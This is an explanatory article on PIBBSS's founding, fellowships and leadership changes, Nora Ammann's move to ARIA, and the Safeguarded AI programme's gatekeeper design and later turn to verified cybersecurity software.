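# Who has led PIBBSS: founders, staff and Nora Ammann's move to ARIA

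## How PIBBSS began and who ran it until 2024

PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is a nonprofit that brings researchers from the natural and social sciences into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Nora Ammann and a colleague who publishes as TJ founded it in 2021, and Ammann led it until mid-2024, when she left for ARIA, a British government research funder. The organisation has since been renamed Principles of Intelligence, but its oldest programme, a summer fellowship, is still called PIBBSS.

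AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. Much of the worry in 2021 concerned machines that nobody had built yet, so there was little to experiment on. The founders' idea was to learn from existing systems such as brains, ecosystems, ant colonies and legal institutions, whose behaviour whole disciplines have studied for decades. *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022* describes the bet as using that knowledge for alignment while watching for the places where the likeness between a natural system and an AI breaks down. In the second fellowship, for example, Matthew Lutz, who had studied the collective behaviour of army ants, ran experiments on what a group of language models might be able to do that a single, more powerful model could not. Ammann and Dušan D. Nešić, who ran that round, reported his work in *Retrospective: PIBBSS Fellowship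 2023*.

The PIBBSS fellowship pairs a researcher from a field such as ecology with an experienced alignment researcher for about three months, because alignment researchers seldom have time to learn another field properly and researchers elsewhere have little professional reason to learn alignment. The fellow, typically a doctoral student or a postdoc, does the research full-time on a stipend, and the alignment researcher acts as mentor. Mentors have included Abram Demski, John Wentworth and davidad, under whom Ammann later went to work at ARIA. In the first year the mentors also proposed the projects, so an analogy between fields was pursued only if someone in alignment cared enough to spend a summer on it. Research affiliates, who first joined in January 2024, are more experienced than fellows. They bring their own research plans, draw a salary and stay for six months or longer.

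Ryan Kidd, whose own organisation MATS also trains AI safety researchers, gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 and explained why in a comment on PIBBSS's fundraising page. Kidd thought that PIBBSS mainly backed basic research, some of it unlikely to succeed, which might prove critical if more ordinary approaches to alignment fail. Kidd preferred MATS's mix of basic and applied work as an overall strategy, but supported PIBBSS because existing institutions neglected the kind of research it funds.

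### The founders and the first fellowship

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi introduced the fellowship on 18 December 2021 in the earliest post under the *PIBBSS* tag on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of alignment takes place. Shimi only helped with the writing and credited the ideas to the two organisers, Ammann and TJ, whom PIBBSS has since named as its founders. PIBBSS gave 2022 as its founding year when it advertised for affiliates in October 2023, presumably counting from the first fellowship, but Ammann and the organisation have otherwise given 2021.

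At first, PIBBSS looked more like a summer programme than an organisation. Its first call for applications listed three partners: Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study, in Prague, and two groups concerned with existential risk, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and its Swiss counterpart. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, provided the money. Ammann calls herself "co-founder and head" of PIBBSS in the Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann*, and says her background is in complex systems, philosophy of science and political philosophy.

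The two founders worked with at least two other organisers. At the end of the first year, PIBBSS thanked Anna Gadjdova and Cara Selvarajah as fellow members of the organising team, without calling either a founder. It also thanked many other helpers, including Tan Zhi Xuan, a doctoral student at MIT who later joined the board and who PIBBSS says was involved from the start.

The first fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from about mid-June to early September 2022, with 20 fellows and 14 mentors. Around five were philosophers, four came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Before it began, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. They received $3,000 a month and had weekly check-ins and a talk roughly every fortnight. They also had two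 retreats, one outside Oxford at the beginning and one near Prague a few weeks before the end.

The summer was also a test for Ammann and TJ, who had not known whether strong scientists from these fields would apply or whether people with such varied backgrounds would keep working on alignment afterwards. PIBBSS was encouraged by the applicants, although it had failed to attract many people from legal theory, political theory and similar fields. It had seen no evidence that fellows would leave alignment, but admitted that it was largely too early to tell. The organisers estimated that at least 6–10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research programmes, and at least 11–15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment.

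Roughly half of the projects dealt with conceptual questions, such as what makes something an agent or how complex adaptive systems learn, and about half of those gained momentum. Projects on prosaic alignment, which means aligning the kind of machine-learning systems that companies already build, had a harder time, and mentors were less excited about them. A philosopher and an alignment theorist who both want to know what a goal is already share a vocabulary, while an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning has to help invent one. The prosaic projects that did succeed tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning. Outside expertise was therefore of limited use by itself, and PIBBSS responded by planning more teaching in machine learning.

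The failure the organisers put first was that progress had "insufficiently translated into communicable research output" before the summer ended. They suspected this was partly because fellows concerned about their academic careers aimed for papers when a forum post would have reached other researchers sooner. A reader who asked why the organisers had not linked to the research was told that much of it was still unpublished. Some teams had submitted manuscripts, some wanted to develop the work further first, and some projects had only been meant to inform the mentor's own research. A month later PIBBSS told applicants for the second round that it was "overall pleased" with the first. Someone asked where to read about the projects and was told that most fellows were still working on publishable results.

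All the estimates of progress are the organisers' own judgements, published while they were applying for money to run the fellowship again. The estimate of "at least 6–10" may well have been fair, but so little of the work was public in December 2022 that outsiders could check very little. The mentors offer a slightly more independent view. Ten of the 14 answered a survey, and eight of those ten said the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. According to PIBBSS, a project on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning that began in the 2022 fellowship later appeared at the cognitive science conference CogSci in 2024.

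### The search for a project manager, and Nešić's arrival

By then the founders had started looking for someone else to run the programme. On 19 September 2022 PIBBSS advertised for a full-time project manager, who would be responsible for the second fellowship and manage one to three other people. TJ and Ammann would support the new manager and pass on what they had learned from the first round. They wanted to hire as soon as possible, by early October at the latest.

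Nešić joined around this time. In *New Executive Team & Board*, Ammann wrote on 1 July 2024 that he had been leading operations for "the last ~2 years", which, taken literally, means since mid-2022. The fundraising page gives autumn 2022, which fits the bylines better. On the AI Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page, Nešić is not in the byline of the December 2022 retrospective and first appears as a co-author on the call for the second fellowship, posted on 12 January 2023.

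Nešić probably filled the advertised job, perhaps under a broader title, but this is an inference from dates and duties. The timing of his arrival fits the September advertisement, and he then did the work it described, running the 2023 fellowship with Ammann. The two estimated that organising it took about 1.5 full-time posts, split between two people. That would fit a full-time manager and a half-time director, but they did not say how much each of them worked. Nešić gives his title as Director of Operations, and neither he nor PIBBSS links his arrival to the advertisement in these accounts.

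Nešić was an unusual hire for a research programme because his background wasn't in alignment research. According to PIBBSS, he had spent ten years running private companies and nonprofits, including Rotary and EA Serbia, had taught economics and finance at university, and was working on a doctorate in finance. His own profile adds corporate coaching and years of charity work in China, where he built up volunteer clubs with no funds. EA Serbia, a local effective altruism group, was new when he came to PIBBSS. Its founders announced the first meeting, for 9 October 2022, in *EA Serbia is now launching*. His experience was in getting groups of people housed, paid and organised, and the fellowship needed a good deal of that.

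The extra capacity went into the second round, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. In 2022 fellows could choose whether to come to Prague, but in 2023 Ammann and Nešić brought the whole cohort there for six weeks and provided office space and accommodation. To address the output problem, they had each fellow submit reports at the start, middle and end on the project's goal, its plan and the ways it might fail, and they closed the summer with a public symposium that drew about 170 visitors. The organisers judged the research output considerably better than the year before. This was again their own opinion, but outsiders had more evidence to judge by this time, because many of the projects were public by the end. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, used the fellowship to begin a paper on making AI developers liable for catastrophic risks, and the paper later attracted press coverage.

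TJ's role is less clear. Ammann shares the byline on the December 2022 reflections with an account named particlemania, apparently TJ's. The January 2023 call for applications carries only Ammann's and Nešić's names. TJ developed the reading groups for the 2023 fellowship but was not one of the two people who ran it, and by April 2024 was not among the full-time staff. TJ's role in running the programme therefore seems to have shrunk around the start of 2023 and ended, at least as a full-time post, by spring 2024. Neither founder gave a date or reason for the change in these posts.

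### Affiliates, Teixeira and the April 2024 hiring round

Three months is a short time to learn a new field and produce something in it. In their 2022 reflections, the organisers had suggested a longer programme for people able to do this kind of research independently. Ammann and Nešić announced it on 10 October 2023. PIBBSS offered affiliates $5,000 a month for six months of full-time work, with a possible extension to 12 months and some hope of permanent positions later. Affiliates had to write quarterly reports and attend retreats about four times a year. PIBBSS would provide a contact person for regular calls about the research, introductions, office space and help with computing. It expected to take on two to six people in the first six months, and by January 2024 it was hosting five.

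Those calls required somebody who could discuss the research in detail, and Lucas Teixeira took on that work. Ammann wrote on 1 July 2024 that Teixeira had joined "a bit over 8 months ago", which puts the start in the second half of October 2023. The bylines are consistent with this, since Teixeira did not sign the affiliate announcement of 10 October but signed the call for the 2024 fellowship on 12 January. Teixeira was research manager for the affiliates and also collaborated with them on their projects.

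Teixeira had trained in philosophy, anthropology and computer science, and had previously worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. PIBBSS says Teixeira started there as an "Applied Epistemologist", using the history and philosophy of science to help researchers who were stuck, and helped run Refine, a programme for people developing new approaches to alignment. Teixeira later became a research engineer on Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation agenda, a plan to build AI that reasons in ways people can follow. This engineering experience mattered because scientists from theoretical fields often arrive without having run machine-learning experiments. PIBBSS gives the example of Adam Shai, a neuroscientist and affiliate who was applying computational mechanics, a theory from physics about how systems carry the information they need for prediction, to the inner workings of language models. PIBBSS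 reports that its support significantly improved the quality and speed of Shai's experiments, partly because of Teixeira's experience. This claim comes from a page that asks for donations, so it may be overstated, but Shai's results did become one of the most upvoted posts on LessWrong that year.

By spring 2024 PIBBSS had three full-time staff. On 9 April Ammann, Teixeira and Nešić invited people to try out for the core team, mostly through paid work trials between April and early June. PIBBSS listed Ammann as co-founder, Teixeira under programmes and Nešić under operations. The new role had no fixed job description. Candidates could be researchers, engineers, organisers or managers with a few years of relevant experience. Whoever joined would have a say in what the organisation should become.

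That last point was open because PIBBSS was changing direction. Since the affiliates had started in January, it had been shifting resources from general training and events to research ideas that its own team found promising, and it expected this to continue through 2024. It claimed to have supported about 50 researchers through three-month fellowships, but the 2022 and 2023 cohorts add up to 38, so the total presumably included the fellows it was then selecting for the coming summer. The advertisement listed management and leadership among the desired skills, and less than three months later Ammann announced that she was stepping down.

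## Why Nora Ammann left for ARIA and what she has done there

On 1 July 2024 Ammann announced that she had accepted a job at ARIA as Technical Specialist on the Safeguarded AI programme. She would work under David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who had mentored for PIBBSS. She wrote that he had encouraged her to apply and that she had not considered leaving PIBBSS before then. "It wasn't an easy choice to make", she added. She still believed in the organisation's mission and people and was excited about the team's direction.

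In her account, she explains how she came to apply but not why she preferred the new job. Safeguarded AI had tens of millions of pounds to spend while PIBBSS had three full-time staff, and Dalrymple's plan was the kind of ambitious theoretical work that PIBBSS existed to encourage. These things may have influenced her, but she didn't mention them. She didn't mention any disagreement either, although a departing director would hardly do so in a post that donors and staff were going to read. Her taking a seat on PIBBSS's new board is better evidence that she meant her kind words about it. She wrote that she and the team had been preparing for the change "for a while", so she had presumably decided some weeks or months before July. She did not say when Dalrymple first approached her.

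### ARIA and the plan for Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds high-risk research and is modelled on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. Each Programme Director has a fixed term to choose a goal, fund teams to pursue it and show progress. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the term is typically three years, with a possible two more. ARIA expects directors to stop projects that aren't working and put more into those that are. It argues that a deadline makes people bolder and more decisive.

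Technical Specialists are the scientists and engineers who help a director choose research areas, evaluate proposals and oversee projects, according to ARIA's *Introducing our Technical Specialists* (2025). Ammann had run a small organisation of her own, and in this role she would help run someone else's much larger programme. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million.

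Dalrymple designed the programme because he thought the usual safety tests for AI were too weak. In these tests, an evaluator asks a model a finite set of questions and counts the unsafe answers, but finding none is little evidence of how the model would answer other questions. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a stronger standard, in which developers would define a range of conditions that an AI system might meet and then prove that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a stated limit in every one of them.

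One use Dalrymple had in mind was an AI that balances an electricity grid. Engineers and AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they don't know about it, and humans would review every change to the model. The humans would then write a safety specification that defines what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. In Dalrymple's sample specification, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

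The developers next train a neural network to control the grid, using a method that makes its behaviour easier to verify. Another AI searches for a proof that this controller meets the specification under all the conditions in the model. If it finds one, it produces a certificate, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check. The controller goes into use only if the certificate passes. If the proof is invalid, the software returns an error message or a counterexample, and the AI tries again.

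Dalrymple called this safeguard a "gatekeeper". Its advantage is that nobody has to trust the AI that finds the proof, because even a proof that is hard to find can be checked mechanically. The weak point is the model of the grid, because the proof does not cover any kind of failure the engineers left out of it. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of humans to audit the models.

He divided the work into three technical areas: TA1 for the modelling language and proof-checking tools, TA2 for the machine learning, and TA3 for tests in industries such as energy, supply chains and clinical trials. He also had a much larger political aim. If the method worked well enough, he hoped governments and companies would agree to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees, until the world had adequate defences against AI that escapes human control. In his simplified game-theoretic model,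 rivals would have reason to keep to this agreement if the wait was under 15 years and the restricted systems meanwhile earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth.

### Technical Specialist, 2024–2025

The programme grew quickly after Ammann arrived. On 7 August 2024, ARIA introduced Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, as the programme's Scientific Director (ARIA, 2024). By April 2025, ARIA had chosen nine teams across the UK for TA3 (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

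ARIA seldom credits particular decisions to its specialists, so it is hard to tell how much of this was Ammann's doing. Her own publications are more informative. In January 2025 she defended the general approach in a LessWrong post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. That August the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a report she wrote in a personal capacity on using hardware to verify how people use AI chips.

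Her work is clearest in the decision to abandon most of TA2. ARIA was about to choose a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning methods that the gatekeeper needed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had found the same. Dalrymple now thought that AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary capabilities anyway, so a dedicated team was worth much less than when he planned the programme.

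Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could end the competition so close to the deadline. He quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive then approved. Dalrymple's account of the conversation doesn't record what Ammann said.

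The money went to TA1. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 revision of Dalrymple's plan, puts the amount at £18 million, nearly a third of the budget. Dalrymple wanted to use it to widen the tools so that people could verify software and computer hardware as well as the physical systems he originally had in mind.

### The succession

A few months later Dalrymple decided to become the programme's Technical Advisor, and Ammann took over as Programme Director. ARIA wrote in its notice that she had "effectively been running Safeguarded AI alongside davidad".

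The notice has no date, but Ammann probably took over between January and April 2026. Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), a podcast episode released on 7 January, still introduced her as a technical specialist, although that introduction could have been slightly out of date. On 30 April ARIA wrote that the handover had happened "recently". Dalrymple had served almost three years, about the normal term. ARIA used the change to illustrate the benefits of fixed terms, and argued that its programmes should continue after the people who start them leave.

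ARIA's accounts of when Ammann became involved do not quite match her own. In April 2026 the agency wrote that she had shaped the programme "from the start as its Science + Technology Lead", and in its notice it wrote that she had helped run it as Technical Specialist "since before it began". But Dalrymple published his plan in February 2024, and Ammann wrote on 1 July that she had only recently accepted the job.

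ARIA announced that it would hire a new Technical Specialist once Ammann was promoted. By November 2026, Agustín Martínez Suñé, who works on formal verification and machine learning, was on the team as Science + Technology Lead, which seems to be Ammann's old job under a new name.

The dates depend on what counts as the beginning. Ammann writes that the programme has been under way since mid-2024, when she joined, so she and ARIA may both be counting from the start of the funded work. She had already contributed to the ideas by co-writing, in May 2024, a position paper with Dalrymple, Bengio and others on "guaranteed safe AI", the family of methods to which the programme belongs. ARIA later referred readers to that paper for a description of the approach. "From the start" is therefore a fair description of her part in running the programme. The evidence for "since before it began" is weaker,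 and the original plan of February 2024 appeared under Dalrymple's name alone.

### The turn to cybersecurity

Ammann inherited a programme whose political aim was international agreement on gatekeepers. In her revised plan, she wrote that timely agreement now looked less likely and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient instead. ARIA added that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available, a hope it now considered refuted. If attackers will have powerful AI whatever the programme does, it makes sense to strengthen their targets.

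ARIA therefore cancelled the second round of TA3, which would have funded more work on physical systems such as power grids, and made cybersecurity the main application. Teams from the first round could finish their projects. The programme still uses models, specifications and checkable proofs, but will now apply them to ordinary software, much of which AI will help to write, before returning to AI systems that control power grids.

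This change began before Ammann took charge. In November 2025, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. Ammann discussed secure code and resilience on the January podcast, where she was still introduced as a specialist. As director, she wrote the new plan, which ARIA published in May 2026, and started spending money on it.

Ammann (2026) made the public case for formal methods in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to the Society for Technological Advancement. These methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification requires. AI models can now find software flaws that experts have missed for decades, and they help attackers and defenders about equally. But defenders also have to install each repair without disrupting the systems people rely on, and each repair fixes only one flaw, whereas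 a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Her main precedent was HACMS, a DARPA programme that used formal methods to build flight-control software, including a helicopter's, that expert attackers could not break.

Formal methods have remained a specialist's tool because they take so much work. Ammann's example was seL4, the small core of an operating system, which took about 27 person-years to verify although it has only 9,300 lines of code. She thought AI could reduce this work, since it has become good at searching for proofs. In one 2025 test with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one programming language but only 27% in another. She admitted that AI does not remove the other difficulty, writing a specification that captures what a real system should do.

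ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals dated 20 May, was partly a response to that problem. It offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams" to build verified software and one independent "red team" to try to break it. The teams work in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build and verify their software for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing a new target. An attack can expose a mistake in the specification that no proof would reveal. But even perfect software would leave people open to phishing and other deception, and ARIA estimated that attacks on software alone account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

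By late November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, more projects and slightly more money than it had planned in May. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Funded projects* page showed several of the older TA1 theory projects as closed in September, while others continued.

Ammann still does some of the kind of work she did before ARIA. MATS lists her as leading a stream on founding organisations and building the field, alongside her job as Programme Director. ARIA's first cybersecurity teams were due to start on 1 September 2026 and finish by the end of November 2027, a month before Safeguarded AI is due to end. A normal three-year term as director would keep Ammann at ARIA for more than a year after that, but when the agency announced her appointment, it did not say how long her term would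 be.

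## How PIBBSS replaced her and who has led it since

PIBBSS replaced Ammann with two people who already worked there. Lucas Teixeira took charge of research, and Dušan D. Nešić stayed in charge of operations. Ammann announced the change on 1 July 2024 and called the pair the Executive Team. PIBBSS also set up a board, which she joined.

### One director's job for two people

Nešić already ran operations and Teixeira already worked with the affiliates on their research, so neither had to learn a new job. Ammann wrote that the team had "done our homework" for the transition. She didn't describe that work, but part of it was evidently a change of strategy. In a reply to Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), she explained that she hadn't been entirely happy with the research PIBBSS produced in its first two years. She had thought about the problem mainly by herself at first and later with Teixeira,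 who therefore helped shape the new strategy before taking over the research. PIBBSS began to act on their conclusions at the start of 2024.

Dividing the job was riskier where research and operations overlapped. PIBBSS paid affiliates a salary, so taking on another researcher affected the budget as well as the research. Ammann did not say who would decide if Teixeira wanted the researcher and Nešić thought PIBBSS couldn't afford it. She also didn't say which of them would deal with large donors, or whether the board could overrule them. In such a small organisation they could probably settle most disagreements by talking, but there was no longer a single director to decide the rest.

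Four people joined Ammann on the board. Tan Zhi Xuan, the MIT doctoral student, had been involved with PIBBSS from the start, and Gabriel Weil, the law professor, had been a fellow in 2023. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was an alignment researcher and a co-founder of Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training. Ben Goldhaber ran FAR Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Nešić later listed the board among the groups that read fellowship applications.

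A former director on the board remembers why the organisation works as it does, but her successors may hesitate to undo her decisions. Ammann seems to have been careful about this risk. In September 2024 she told readers that she no longer made executive or day-to-day decisions and that they shouldn't treat her comments as an authoritative guide to PIBBSS's plans. She also described what she hoped PIBBSS would become, but said that Teixeira and Nešić might disagree and should speak for themselves.

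### Kidd's grant and the new directors' replies

Kidd published the case for the $25,000 grant on 15 September 2024, eleven weeks after the announcement. Kidd valued neglected basic research and thought PIBBSS was a good place to train "connectors", people who link theory with experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. Such people take years to develop, and few employers in AI safety look for them. MATS was a poor place to train them because its programme lasted only ten weeks, plus an optional four months, and it chose participants to suit established mentors. Kidd thought 12–24 months would be ideal. The PIBBSS fellowship is also much shorter than that, although an affiliate could stay for up to a year.

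Kidd also thought PIBBSS was good at recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science, and cited Adam Shai's work on computational mechanics, Weil's on legal liability and Martín Soto's on decision theory. Shai and Weil had both joined while Ammann was director, so their success was better evidence for trusting the organisation than for trusting its new leaders.

Kidd respected Nešić "a lot" and had strongly endorsed Ammann's vision for PIBBSS, but did not know Teixeira, the research director, very well and hoped they would talk soon. Kidd did not feel qualified to judge speculative basic research and wanted to rely on the experts at PIBBSS, so the grant was partly a bet on Teixeira.

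Kidd cautiously chose the minimum amount the project needed, to give other donors time to consider PIBBSS. Kidd might give significantly more later if no better grants turned up or if PIBBSS failed to raise enough elsewhere. Given PIBBSS's large budget and track record, Kidd doubted that the money would make much difference, though some large funders had been moving away from this kind of research. Kidd declared no conflicts of interest, but said openly that MATS runs a comparable programme and compared the two at length.

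Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might be giving up unusual ideas for mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Kidd had also not examined how PIBBSS chose its applicants, and urged it to publish its methods and ask for criticism. The two new directors replied according to their roles, Teixeira about research and Nešić about selection.

Teixeira denied that PIBBSS was abandoning its founding idea of using existing systems as stand-ins for future AI. Today's language models may be closer stand-ins than brains or ant colonies, but Teixeira warned against forgetting that they are only stand-ins. Teixeira wanted theorists to test their ideas on these models early, instead of working through the philosophy, then the mathematics and only then the engineering. The first group of affiliates reflected this preference most clearly. But Teixeira did not think one person's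 taste should limit the fellowship, which served the whole field.

Adam Scholl, a commenter, doubted that scientists like Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended much on quick feedback from the systems of their day, and asked whether PIBBSS would admit such people. Teixeira said yes, and would have been surprised if Carnot and Shannon had gained nothing from the industry of their time. Teixeira explained that the choice of affiliates fairly closely followed Teixeira's own taste and that of a small team that surveyed new research agendas. For the fellowship, a selection committee considered the applicants and the mentors made the final decisions. The research director therefore had much more influence over the choice of affiliates than over the choice of fellows.

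Nešić said that people who knew PIBBSS well read the CVs and letters, and the better candidates then wrote research proposals, had interviews and met possible mentors. PIBBSS had raised its standard as more people applied, so about the same number passed the first stage in each of the past two years. He thought the process worked at the fellowship's current size but would need to become more robust if it grew. To fill its few affiliate places, PIBBSS relied on strong research records, personal recommendations and very limited public rounds.

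Clem, who had led the 2024 fellowship, agreed with Kidd that PIBBSS was not very good at seeking outside views on its selection. Ammann defended the turn towards experiments but thought only about 10–15% of a fellowship cohort should work on empirical machine learning. Above 20%, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential.

### Six months of runway

In an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, PIBBSS told donors that it had enough money to operate for about six more months. The writer, who signed as "ED of Operations", was Nešić, since the same text appears among the comments on his profile. He probably wrote it between July 2024, when he joined the Executive Team, and the organisation's renaming in 2025.

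An extra fellow cost about $20,000 for three months, based on the previous year's costs, so Kidd's grant was enough for one and a quarter fellows if somebody else had already covered PIBBSS's fixed costs, which Nešić said had to come first. He was fairly optimistic about raising the money for those costs. He also told large funders that PIBBSS could use $3 million or more over the next 18 months, at least 120 times Kidd's grant.

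Six months is a short time for an organisation that recruits in winter for a programme the following summer, but it did find more money. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS)* lists about $1 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Only $20,000 of this was an ordinary grant. The other $994,000 was a matching pledge, which normally depends on what other donors give, so the organisation may have received less than the full amount.

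By February 2026, Principles of Intelligence also named Open Philanthropy, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation as funders. Kidd had advised it to find several sources of money because the main funders of technical AI safety were turning to more applied work.

### From PIBBSS to Principles of Intelligence

The fellowship continued without a gap, and the new team ran slightly ahead of the old timetable. PIBBSS published its retrospective on the 2024 round on 20 December 2024 and invited applications for 2025 four days later, according to LessWrong's list of posts tagged *PIBBSS*. Under Ammann, the 2023 retrospective came out the following February, and the last two calls for applications both appeared on 12 January. In January 2025 the new team added a track on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems and people can work together. The 2025 fellowship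 had 17 fellows in residence, slightly fewer than either of the first two rounds.

The organisation probably changed its name during 2025. It was still PIBBSS when it announced the new track on 9 January 2025, but in an advertisement for the 2026 fellowship a year later it was "PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS". The 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund went to "Principles of Intelligence".

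The organisation did not explain the new name in these notices. The old one was hard to remember and long to write out, which may be why it changed. The new name also leaves out biological and social systems, which suits an organisation whose own researchers were spending more time on neural networks. It was still interested in other fields, though. The fellowship kept the old name, and its 2026 call still invited neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists, economists and political theorists.

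### Hiring in 2026

PIBBSS had three full-time staff in spring 2024. Two years later, Principles of Intelligence was advertising for a director for the PIBBSS fellowship, a research manager in London, and research scientists and engineers for its division on "ambitious mechanistic interpretability". The deadline to apply was 22 March 2026.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the internal parts of a neural network compute. The organisation wanted new methods for breaking trained models into parts people can understand, and new kinds of network that would be easier to understand from the start. Some jobs were temporary, to help finish papers for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, but good temporary staff could be considered for permanent jobs. Principles of Intelligence later advertised for full-time research scientists to start in July 2026, with a salary range of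 £100,000–£250,000. They would study how the structure of training data shapes what a model learns, and build artificial datasets for testing interpretability tools.

Kidd's worry about a move towards interpretability therefore looks partly justified, though much of this work is still basic research. The organisation also offered two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, in which researchers would look for mathematical foundations for interpretability. It seems to have added a large research programme without narrowing the fellowship to match.

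The fellowship director would join the core team, set the programme's strategy, run the summer and winter selection rounds and supervise fellows and affiliates around the world. The founders had run the first fellowship themselves, but by 2026 the organisation wanted someone whose only job was the fellowship. The research manager would look after that summer's PIBBSS fellows and a second group at the Iliad Fellowship, a three-month programme in London run with a partner organisation. PIBBSS's own fellowship had also moved to London and now paid $4,000 a month plus housing support, up from $3,000 in 2022.

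In July 2026 it was mainly hiring people to run the organisation itself. *Exciting opportunities at Principles of Intelligence, the Simon Institute, and LEEP* (2026) lists openings for a finance specialist, a compliance and operations manager, event coordinators, a senior communications associate and a personal assistant. The organisation employs people in several countries and holds money for others, so it needs a compliance manager more than a group of three would.

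The assistant would split the week between Principles of Intelligence and AIXI Labs, a small AI safety nonprofit in London. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. Nobody can build it, but researchers can prove results about variants of it and then test whether those results hold for real AI agents. According to AIXI Labs, its core team is Cole Wyeth, the executive director; Marcus Hutter, who leads its research; and Aram Ebtekar.

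AIXI Labs said in its launch announcement that Principles of Intelligence is its fiscal sponsor, meaning an established nonprofit that receives and administers money for a newer project. Two PIBBSS fellows, Mikhail Mironov and Damini Kusum, were working with AIXI Labs at the time. According to Principles of Intelligence's *Personal Assistant at AIXI Labs and PrincInt*, Wyeth needed an assistant for less than 20 hours a week, so applicants who wanted a full-time job would spend the other half of their time helping "a research director" at Principles of Intelligence.

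### Who leads the organisation now

That research director may be Teixeira, but the advertisement gives no name, and "a research director" could mean that there is more than one. It is unclear whether Teixeira and Nešić still lead the organisation together in late 2026, or who sits on the board. The evidence is much more recent for some people than for others:

| Person | Role from July 2024 | Latest evidence |
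|---|---|---|
| Lucas Teixeira | Executive Team, research | Replied to Kidd about PIBBSS's research, September 2024 or later |
| Dušan D. Nešić | Executive Team, operations | Forum profile gave his job as Director of Operations, June 2026 |
| Nora Ammann | Board | Wrote that she served on the board, about September 2024 |
| Tan Zhi Xuan | Board | On the home page as part of the organisation's community, February 2026 |
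| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | Board | On the home page as part of the organisation's community, February 2026 |
| Gabriel Weil | Board | On the home page as a former fellow, February 2026 |
| Ben Goldhaber | Board | Ammann's announcement, July 2024 |

Nešić is the most likely of the seven to have stayed. He lives in Serbia, and in July 2026 Principles of Intelligence expected its new communications employee to spend three weeks in Belgrade that September before working remotely. Training new staff there makes most sense if some of the people who run the organisation are there too. His profile may be out of date, though, since it still calls the organisation PIBBSS.

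Teixeira's position is harder to judge. PIBBSS expanded the kind of research Teixeira favoured, which uses quick tests on current AI models, but it could have done that under someone else.

The February 2026 home page lists Tan and Gietelink Oldenziel among researchers, mentors and advisers without giving their roles, so it doesn't show who was on the board. Dalrymple is on the same list. The page also quotes Agustín Martínez Suñé, now at ARIA, who says the PIBBSS fellowship played a key part in his move from computer science into AI safety. PIBBSS and Safeguarded AI therefore still have people in common, whether or not Ammann is still on the board.
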